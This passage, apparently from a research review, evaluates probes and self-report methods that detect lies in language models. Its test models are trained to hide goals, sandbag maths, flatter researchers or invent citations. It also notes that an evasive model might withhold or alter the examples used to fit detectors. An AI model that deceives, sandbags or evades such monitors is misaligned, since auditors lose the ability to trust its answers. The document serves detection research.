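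A probe that detects only a "Yes" reply, or only a lie in the earlier answer, predicts the label correctly half the time. To do better, it must detect whether the reply fits the earlier answer.

Another 18% of the data comes from families in which models wrote the lies themselves. The remaining 6% covers cases such as an assistant misreporting what a tool returned. FIBS therefore covers much more than instructed lies. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning, although all the organisms reason before they answer.

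Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probes. A linear probe and a small neural network read only the final token. They fitted each of these at six layers and then averaged across the layers. The other two probes read all the tokens of the last exchange at all six layers together. One summarises how the activations vary from token to token. The other, the small transformer mentioned earlier, compares tokens with one another and then compares layers.

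With the reasoning removed and "Did you respond truthfully?" added, the four probes had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91 across the eight organisms. The results for the transformer probe were:

| Organism | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hides its concern for animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% |
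| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% |
| Maths Sandbagger | 0.63 | 5% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Bird-labs, enterprise tier | 1.00 | 94% |
| Median | 0.91 | 40% |

The Maths Sandbagger is the clear exception, and it is uncertain whether the probe or the label is wrong there. The more complex probe was not always better. On the organism that assumes the user is a woman, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.90 and the transformer probe 0.81.

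### Why the two studies disagree

For a more direct comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues also applied their probe to the denials themselves, leaving the reasoning in and adding no follow-up question. Their probe's median AUROC on the seven shared organisms was 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The third column below averages the figures from the previous table, which were measured with the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added.

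| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Transformer, reasoning kept | Transformer, reasoning removed | Linear probe at one layer, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four AuditBench behaviours | About 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Two gender secrets | About 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Maths Sandbagger | About 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74–0.86 |

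The last column gives the range for linear probes fitted on FIBS at the four deepest of the six layers, which helps to show how much of the gap comes from the probe's architecture. At the best of these layers, switching from a linear probe to the transformer accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap, leaving at most about 0.11 for everything else. At the worst, it accounts for 0.21, more than the whole gap, so a linear probe fitted on FIBS was no better there than the Did-You-Lie probe.

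So the fitting data might contribute anything from nothing to about 0.11. Even the upper figure is generous, because Hollinsworth and colleagues identified the best layer using the test answers. They also didn't separate the data from several other differences:

- **Base model.** The Did-You-Lie results average organisms built on Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, while the FIBS results use only Qwen 3.6.
- **Position.** The Did-You-Lie probe reads the organism's reply to a follow-up question. In this comparison, the FIBS probe reads the denial itself.
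- **Honest answers.** Cooney and colleagues used control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age. Hollinsworth and colleagues used denials of goals that other organisms have, and dropped any whose reasoning looked suspicious.
- **Questions.** The two studies asked partly different questions about the hidden goals. This seems to matter little, because the FIBS probe had a median of 0.93 on questions released with the organisms and 0.95 on new ones.

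The reasoning may matter a good deal for the gender secrets, where the transformer averages 0.95 with the reasoning in context and 0.82 without it. The lower score is about the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's. On the AuditBench behaviours, the transformer still outperforms the Did-You-Lie probe without the reasoning.

Architecture also seems to matter less when there is a follow-up question. All four types of probe did about equally well with the question, but without it the transformer clearly beat the single-layer linear probes. Perhaps the model combines the relevant information when it answers the question, so the probe has less to combine. This is only a partial explanation, because the linear probes also had the benefit of averaging six layers when there was a follow-up question.

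Researchers could easily test the contribution of the data by fitting the Did-You-Lie probe's architecture on FIBS, fitting the transformer on the Did-You-Lie data, and running both on the same denials. The outcome is hard to predict from existing results. On agents with a secret side task, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance kept improving up to the full 153,000 training transcripts. For a fixed number of transcripts, the number of families made little difference once there were at least 15,000. When Cooney and colleagues tried more varied prompts for the instructed probe, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

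### What a flag is worth

An AUROC of 0.91 sounds close to solving the problem, but an auditor has to choose a threshold. At a 2% false-positive rate, the FIBS transformer caught a median of 40% of the lies. That is a balanced accuracy of

(0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69,

not far above the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues reported for the Did-You-Lie probe. The tests and thresholds differ, so this isn't a fair contest between the probes, but the gap in AUROC makes the practical difference look larger than it may be.

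Suppose an auditor asks a model about 100 possible hidden goals, and the model denies them all but has one of them. The probe has a 40% chance of flagging the false denial. It will also flag about 2% of the 99 honest ones, or roughly two. The chance that any given flag is correct is about

0.40 / (0.40 + 1.98) ≈ 0.17,

or one in six. Even with the 94% detection rate for bird-labs, it would be only about one in three.

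The probe is more useful if another method has already narrowed the list of candidate goals. If one of ten candidates is real, about 69% of flags would be correct, though the auditor would still miss the real goal 60% of the time. Asking more questions about each goal should help, but less than if the answers were independent, because a topic that raises the probe's score once will probably raise it again.

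The absence of a flag is weak evidence that a model is honest. If an auditor begins with a 10% suspicion that the model has a particular goal, an unflagged denial reduces it only to

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.064.

This is far from the confidence that the strong hope for lie detectors requires.

These calculations also assume a well-placed threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the organism's honest denials of other goals. An auditor would need similar denials known to be honest, perhaps about goals that nobody could plausibly have trained into the model. A threshold based on ordinary chat might do much worse, as it did for the instructed probe.

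### Asking the model instead

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with a baseline that needs neither activations nor training data. They ask the organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compute

log p("No") − log p("Yes").

This is called the self-report score, although it can work even when the model doesn't admit to lying. Suppose "No" has a probability of 2% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest answer, with "Yes" taking the rest. The model will almost always answer that it was truthful, but the lie still scores higher (−3.9 versus −6.9).

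Its median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the transformer probe's, and it caught a median of 39% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate, against the probe's 40%. The two methods did well on different organisms:

| Organism | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught, probe | Lies caught, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
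| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |

On these organisms, the probe's overall result doesn't show that access to activations gives an auditor an advantage. Combining the two methods might help, since each catches lies the other misses, but Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't report a combined score.

Self-report may work unusually well here because the organisms' trainers taught them to deny a behaviour but may not have taught them to defend the denial against every later question. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about their fine-tuned models, which had learned to lie but not to keep up the lie when asked to act as lie detectors. By contrast, questioning failed on the sleeper agents described earlier, even though a simple probe worked.

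Model size also matters. When Hopkins and colleagues asked models about lies told under pressure and in similar settings, Qwen3 235B had an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with simple prompting. Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the request, and smaller models were near chance. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves.

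In another setting, where agents pursued a secret side task, the best FIBS probe caught more of the relevant steps than self-report did at a 1% false-positive rate on each of the three largest models. Those agents were following instructions in a system prompt, though, so the result is about instructed deception.

Researchers could test whether a probe adds anything to self-report on trained lies by training a model to insist that it is honest in response to any follow-up question. This would presumably weaken self-report, and the probe would be useful if it still worked. But the probe might also fail, because training that changes the model's replies can also change the activations that produce them.

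### A new probe for every organism

Both studies fit a new probe for each organism, so the eight AUROCs in the FIBS results come from eight different probes. Only the dataset and the training procedure carry over between organisms. Neither study tests whether one fixed direction detects lies in several models.

Refitting is reasonable for an auditor who has the model's weights, and it lets the probe adapt to general changes that fine-tuning made to the activations. But it can require the model's cooperation. The organism itself has to lie, confess and double down on request to produce the Did-You-Lie data. Cooney and colleagues dropped their 14th organism because it couldn't supply these examples reliably. A model trying to avoid detection might refuse to supply them, or might lie differently on request than it does by itself. FIBS avoids the problem of refusal because its transcripts already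 exist and any model can process them.

One detector in the FIBS study did transfer without refitting. Hollinsworth and colleagues applied an activation oracle trained on activations from the original Qwen 3.6 27B to all eight organisms, and its median AUROC was 0.94. So the organisms' activations stayed similar enough to the original model's for this detector to work. But the oracle is a full language model that reads every layer and every token, so its success doesn't mean that a single direction would transfer.

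This would be simple to check because all eight organisms are Qwen 3.6 27B with a small set of added weights. Researchers could fit one linear probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to each organism. If AUROC stayed high but the old threshold no longer worked, the likely cause would be a constant shift from fine-tuning, and a new threshold might be enough. If AUROC also fell, the probe would need refitting.

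## Whether directions from trained deceivers work in untrained models

Researchers hope that training models to deceive will help them detect lies that no one trained a model to tell. The fine-tuned models are useful as training data for this only if a direction fitted on them also works in a model that never had their training. Fitting a new probe for each fine-tuned model doesn't test that.

### The transfer test

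A direct test would go as follows:

1. Take one base model and fine-tune several copies of it to deceive in different ways.
2. Fit a direction on the copies' own activations, with lies that passed a belief check on one side and honest answers on the other.
3. Choose the layer, the token and the threshold using organisms that played no part in the fitting.
4. Freeze these choices, along with which end of the direction counts as deceptive.
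5. Apply the direction to a model that nobody deliberately fine-tuned to deceive, on lies it told without instructions and on honest answers to similar questions.
6. Report the AUROC, the share of lies above the threshold and the share of honest answers above it.

The obvious model on which to test a trained deceiver's direction is the original base model, because its activations are directly comparable with those of its fine-tuned copies. Refitting the direction on the model being tested would only test whether the fitting method works there too, and it would require labelled lies from that model, which researchers lack.

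Researchers could also fit a direction on an untrained model's spontaneous lies and apply it to models trained to deceive. Success would show that the two kinds of lie have something in common, but it wouldn't guarantee that a direction from trained deceivers works in untrained models. In Luikham's comparison of spontaneous and instructed lies, probes fitted on spontaneous lies did well on instructed ones, but probes fitted on instructed lies did noticeably worse on spontaneous ones.

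### How close existing experiments come

Several experiments carry out some of these steps.

| Experiment | Fitted on | Applied to | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defection probes | Yes/no answers, in the organism | The same organism | Trained lies in the fitting data, and an untrained recipient |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Instructed lies, in the organism | The same organism | Trained lies in the fitting data, and an untrained recipient |
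| FIBS probes on ordinary models | Ready-made transcripts, in the ordinary model | The same model | Activations from an organism |
| Activation oracle | The original model's activations | Eight organisms | A single direction, and the forward order |
| Misalignment direction | One misaligned model | Other misaligned models | A focus on deception, and an untrained recipient |

Models that became misleading through training on human feedback are suitable for testing whether these directions transfer, and defection probes failed on them. But the probing method normally computes a new direction in each model without using any trained lies, so its failure is weak evidence about a direction fitted on the lies of a model fine-tuned to deceive.

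The activation oracle is the clearest case of something moving between an original model and its organisms without refitting. Hollinsworth and colleagues use it in two passes. In the first, the organism processes a conversation that ends with "Did you respond truthfully?" and a filled-in "Yes", and the researchers record its activations at every layer and token. In the second, the oracle, which is the original Qwen 3.6 27B with a different set of added weights, receives a prompt made of placeholder tokens and a question about whether the assistant was truthful. The researchers replace the activations at the placeholders with the recorded ones, so the oracle has the organism's activations but not its text. The score is

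P(No) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

On the eight organisms, this score had AUROCs between 0.80 and 1.00. The natural threshold would be 0.5, above which the oracle gives "No" a higher probability than "Yes". Lies generally scored above 0.5 on only three organisms, bird-labs and the two that hide the user's gender. On the other five, lies scored higher than honest answers but mostly stayed below 0.5, so that threshold would have missed most of them. Resetting the threshold for each organism to flag at most 2% of its honest answers still caught only 6–44% of the lies on those five, compared with 88–99% on the other three.

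This is encouraging about ranking answers across models but discouraging about fixed thresholds.

Introspection adapters come closer to the forward order. They are small sets of weights added to a fine-tuned model, meant to get it to describe what it has learned. In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues trained such adapters on many organisms and tested them on others. Training on many organisms should make a method less likely to rely on the quirks of any one, and the same should apply to a direction. However, the test models also had planted behaviours, so the adapters' success could depend on traces left by the planting.

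In work on emergent misalignment, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing a single misalignment direction, taken from one misaligned model, reduced misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on different data. This suggests that similar training can change different copies of a model in the same way. But all of these models had undergone misalignment training, and much of their misbehaviour was open rather than deceptive. A model that lies for some other reason may not use that direction.

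### Organism text inside FIBS

Some of the transcripts in FIBS, the dataset behind the probes in the previous section, do come from organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues took 6,482 of them from models fine-tuned to answer reading questions wrongly after certain trigger phrases, and another 3,350 contain wrong answers from a password-locked model. Together they make up

(6,482 + 3,350) / 163,016 ≈ 6%

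of the dataset. It might seem that the success of FIBS probes on ordinary models shows that organism data transfers.

The organism's answer is always an earlier turn in the conversation, followed by a follow-up question and a reply that the organism didn't write. The label depends on whether that reply is true. The researchers replay this text through whichever model they are probing, and the probes read only the follow-up question and the reply. The researchers therefore don't fit any probes to the soft-trigger or password-locked organisms' own activations.

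Those rows may have little effect on the probes. The number of families made little difference when the probes were tested on agents with a secret side task, even though some of the smaller random collections almost certainly lacked one or both sources of organism text. But those agents had been instructed to pursue the side task, so the comparison doesn't show whether organism text helps probes detect spontaneous lies. An easy way to find out would be to replace the 9,832 transcripts with others and repeat the tests on ordinary models.

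### Answers changed by a hint

A transfer test also needs lies from a model that wasn't trained to deceive, and two of the tests in *Telling FIBS* show that these lies are hard to collect. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran one of them, the multiple-choice test in which a hint changes the model's answer, on nine ordinary models from the Qwen, Nemotron and Kimi families.

The researchers gave Qwen 3.5 397B a question about the Stone Age, and without a hint it chose C ten times out of ten. When the prompt said that the answer key marked D as correct, in one answer the model argued for D without mentioning the key. In its reasoning for that answer, it called C a very strong candidate for the real answer, then settled on D "for the purpose of the exercise". For the honest side, the researchers used the same question with a hint pointing to C. They sampled each prompt up to 16 times to get answers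 that followed the hint without mentioning it, which left 197 to 601 pairs per model.

The label is well supported because the model's answers without the hint are consistent and come from other conversations. It is less clear that the answer was a spontaneous lie. In its reasoning, the model treats the hint as a request to argue for D, so the case seems closer to instructed deception than the setup suggests.

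The researchers, rather than the model, write the tested reply about whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. A good score therefore shows that the probe can tell whether a statement about the model's earlier behaviour is true, but not that it can detect the model's decision to mislead someone.

From Qwen 3.5 9B upwards, the transformer probe's AUROC was close to 1 in the Qwen family, but so was the score from simply asking the model. The results at a fixed threshold are more informative for transfer. The researchers set each threshold so that it flagged 5% of honest FIBS transcripts, then applied it unchanged:

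| Probe and model | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, larger models | 53–97% | 0–7% |
| Transformer and covariance probes, two smallest models | Not comparable | 20–97% |
| Linear probes and small neural networks, all models | At most 42% | Not the limiting factor |

Here "larger" means Qwen 3.5 9B and above, Nemotron-3 Super and Ultra, and Kimi K3, all with the reasoning removed. The covariance probe summarises how activations vary between tokens. On the two smallest models, a high detection rate would mean little because the same thresholds flagged so many honest answers. On the larger models, the simple probes' thresholds were too strict to catch most lies. The linear probes are the most similar to a single frozen direction, so this result is a warning for the transfer test, even though the probes were fitted and tested on data from the same model.

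Another fault of the honest side is that its hint is usually correct, while the hint on the deceptive side is usually wrong, so a probe that detects wrong answers could do well. A better comparison would use cases where the model saw the misleading hint but still gave its original answer, which would make the prompt identical on both sides.

### Political falsehoods

To study higher-stakes lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 politically sensitive questions from Casademunt and colleagues, on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. They sampled answers from five sizes of Qwen 3.5 and from Kimi K3. Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't share the censorship, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to contain a falsehood. The researchers labelled answers that scored above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as honest, and left out the rest.

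With "Did you respond truthfully?" added, all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except Qwen 3.5 2B, where they ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. Asking the model did worse here than on the hint test, with AUROCs of 0.70–0.96 across the Qwen models, though it reached 1.00 on Kimi K3. With fixed thresholds, the transformer probe and the small neural networks caught 86–100% of the deceptive answers on the Qwen models from 9B up and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. On Kimi K3, also with fixed thresholds, the transformer probe caught every deceptive answer, but the linear probe caught only 17%.

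These figures are impressive for lies that nobody planted for the experiment. The researchers fitted the probes on FIBS and didn't adjust them for political questions. But the labels make the task easier than it would be for an auditor.

To begin with, 81–92% of each model's answers fell in the middle of the judge's scale, so the test left them out. The judge graded 69% of Kimi K3's answers as deceptive overall, but only 10.4% scored above 90. Milder falsehoods are probably harder to detect. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on extreme falsehoods and 0.76 on milder ones, and 15% of all falsehoods are extreme. Its AUROC over all of them would be

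0.15 × 0.98 + 0.85 × 0.76 ≈ 0.79.

The honest and deceptive answers also differ in topic. For each model, the honest answers came from between two and 22 of the 90 questions, so a probe could improve its results by recognising which questions the model tends to answer truthfully. Subtracting the score for "No" from the score for "Yes" should reduce this effect. In at least one case, the probe also distinguished between answers to the same question. Qwen 3.5 397B gave two answers about Hong Kong's 2019 district council elections, which the judge scored at 85 and 8, and the probe ranked the first as much more deceptive. A test made up entirely of such pairs would be more convincing.

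The judge's scores also show only that an answer is false. A model isn't lying if it repeats an official account that it has learned and believes. A truthful answer to the same question in another sample is some evidence that the model doesn't believe the false one, but for most of the 90 questions, no sample was clearly truthful. The high AUROCs can't be used as evidence that the model was lying, because they are the result being tested.

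Hollinsworth and colleagues call the censored models natural organisms. The name seems right, because nobody trained them for the experiment but someone probably did train them to give certain answers. On political questions, then, they don't meet a strict definition of an untrained model. They are still useful because their developers used different methods from the people who build organisms and had no reason to make the lies easy to detect. A direction that worked on both kinds of model would be unlikely to depend on one laboratory's training recipe.

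### Whether there is one direction to find

Transfer would be easiest if a model represented all deception along one direction. A probe trained on activations from a model fine-tuned to deny a hidden goal could then detect flattery or invented test results. If different kinds of deception use different directions, researchers would need a separate fine-tuned model for each kind they want to detect.

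Natarajan and colleagues argue for the second view. They wrote 57 pairs of honest and deceptive system prompts and fitted a probe with each pair. They based 23 of the pairs on a taxonomy of deception that includes bluffs, evasion, concealment and half-truths. Replacing the default probe with a single probe, chosen on 150 held-out examples from three of the ten test sets, raised the average AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best taxonomy probe separately for each test set raised the average by 0.108 over the default, to 0.797.

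Some matches make intuitive sense, such as prompts about concealment raising the AUROC on deliberate underperformance from 0.518 to 0.657. On a game in which the model is prompted to lie, the default probe already scored 0.984, and the best taxonomy probe scored 0.985.

However, Natarajan and colleagues chose the matched probes by their scores on the test sets, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. If 20 probes were equally good on average and their scores on a test set varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would still beat the average by about 0.09. The figure of 0.108 is therefore an upper limit. The paper's experiments on synthetic data are better evidence, because they suggest that choosing probes by type can work in advance.

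Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, makes the stronger claim that tests on four sizes of Gemma 3 decisively rule out a single deception direction. In one test, a probe using only the activations' main axis of variation had an AUROC of 0.61–0.80, while a probe using the first five axes had 0.91–0.99.

That comparison doesn't support the conclusion. The first axis is the direction along which activations vary most, which need not be the direction that best separates lies from honest answers. In the four-answer example near the start, the first number varies most, and the first axis would have an AUROC of 0.75. The second number, also a single direction, separates the lies perfectly. Kumar's ordinary linear probes, which each project onto one direction, had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the same dataset.

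The stronger evidence comes from moving probes between datasets. Kumar used factual questions with an instruction to answer honestly or falsely, role-playing scenarios that call for deception, and MASK, a benchmark that gives models a motive to contradict what they believe. The AUROCs on the 27B model were:

| Fitted on | Factual questions | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
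| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe is nearly perfect on its own kind of data, and most are no better than chance on the others. Using the layer that suited the target dataset didn't help. Some results are well below 0.5, which means the probe ranks the two groups backwards.

A result of 0.15 would become 0.85 if researchers reversed the direction, which is why the transfer test has to freeze the sign.

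Even so, failed transfer between two directions doesn't show that they have no deception component in common. Suppose deception adds (1, 0) to the activations in two datasets. In one, the deceptive prompts also add (0, 2), and in the other they add (0, −2). The two fitted directions are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their dot product is

1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3.

Each direction would rank the other dataset backwards, although both contain the same deception vector. Averaging them would recover (1, 0) exactly.

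Kumar's data suggest that the probe may be detecting the deceptive prompt rather than the lie. If so, three datasets with different prompts could easily produce three different directions. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to the factual questions were correct, because the model failed to lie or didn't try. The 4B probe separated these from honest answers just as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998.

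More varied training data helped with another kind of shift, a change in writing style. Probes fitted on plain answers did badly on unfamiliar styles, such as slang or sarcasm, and fell to chance on the 27B model. After Kumar added four other styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. This shows that a linear probe can fail because its training data is too narrow, even when a suitable direction exists, but it doesn't test transfer between kinds of deception.

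The FIBS results are similar. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted linear probes on a broad collection of falsehoods, and in most of the models tested those probes ranked political falsehoods almost perfectly. One explanation is that the follow-up question turns many different lies into the same simple one, a false "Yes". That reply may have a widely shared direction even if the original lies have little in common. If so, researchers should compare model organisms and untrained models at the reply to a follow-up question, and treat transfer on the lie itself as a separate and harder test.

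None of these studies fitted a direction to lies told by models fine-tuned to deceive, so they do not show whether directions from different models would agree with one another or with directions fitted to instructed lies. They do give a practical reason to fit on several such models with different goals.

### A study that would answer the question

Most of the materials for a first transfer test already exist for one model, Qwen 3.5 27B. Cooney and colleagues trained model organisms from it, and Hollinsworth and colleagues collected hinted answers and political falsehoods from the ordinary version. Researchers could fit a direction on the organisms' denials and apply it, without refitting, to the ordinary model's answers.

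A fuller study would compare four sources of fitting data, with the same number of examples from each:

- **Instructed lies.** The ordinary model answers questions honestly or falsely because the prompt tells it to.
- **Organisms.** Several organisms deny their own goals, and the honest side consists of true denials of goals they don't have.
- **Control organisms.** These have the same kind of training but openly admit a harmless behaviour. The contrast is between true answers about that behaviour and true answers about behaviours they lack, so there are no lies on either side.
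- **A mixture.** Half of the examples are instructed lies and half come from the deceptive organisms.

Researchers would read the activations at the same place in all four, such as the reply to "Did you respond truthfully?", and choose a threshold that flags 2% of honest answers in validation data. They would then test each direction on a model organism with a new goal and a different training method, and on the ordinary model, both when a prompt tells it to lie and when it lies without being told to.

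The two tables below use invented numbers to illustrate possible results. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of lies caught. For simplicity, the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the threshold still flags 2% of honest answers in every test set.

If the direction really transferred:

| Fitted on (invented results) | Held-out organism | Ordinary model told to lie | Natural lies |
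|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.80, 19% | 0.97, 73% | 0.72, 11% |
| Organisms | 0.94, 56% | 0.88, 35% | 0.86, 30% |
| Control organisms | 0.53, 3% | 0.51, 2% | 0.50, 2% |
| Mixture | 0.93, 51% | 0.96, 66% | 0.88, 35% |

If the direction were a training artifact:

| Fitted on (invented results) | Held-out organism | Ordinary model told to lie | Natural lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.80, 19% | 0.97, 73% | 0.72, 11% |
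| Organisms | 0.95, 61% | 0.60, 5% | 0.54, 3% |
| Control organisms | 0.90, 40% | 0.55, 3% | 0.52, 2% |
| Mixture | 0.94, 56% | 0.96, 66% | 0.71, 10% |

The organism direction does equally well on the held-out organism in both tables, so that result alone doesn't distinguish the two outcomes, but the results from the control organisms do. In the second table, a direction fitted without any lies still detects the held-out organism's denials, perhaps because it responds to questions about anything the model was specially trained on. If so, it would have nothing to detect in an ordinary model, which has had no such training.

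In the first table, the organisms raise the AUROC for natural lies from 0.72 to 0.86. In the second, the mixture does no better on natural lies than instructed lies alone, so building the organisms was unnecessary.

If the organism direction worked when the ordinary model was prompted to lie but failed on natural lies, the organisms would probably have inherited something from the prompted model that supplied their training text. A high AUROC on natural lies with almost none caught would again suggest a shift in the scores.

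If the direction from a trained deceiver fails on natural lies, the cause could also be wrong labels or activations that contain no usable signal. To check, researchers could fit another probe on half of the natural lies and test it on questions from the other half. If that probe also did badly, there would be little reason to expect the deceiver's direction to do well.

The study would need many natural lies to give a precise result. If a direction is no better than chance, 100 lies and 100 honest answers give a 95% margin of about ±0.08 on its AUROC, provided the answers are independent. If they came from only 20 questions on each side and answers to the same question were nearly identical, the margin would be closer to ±0.18, and an AUROC of 0.65 would be compatible with no transfer. New questions and new reasons for lying would therefore help more than further samples from the old questions.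 The reasons matter because a result based only on censorship or only on hints might not extend to lies told for other reasons.
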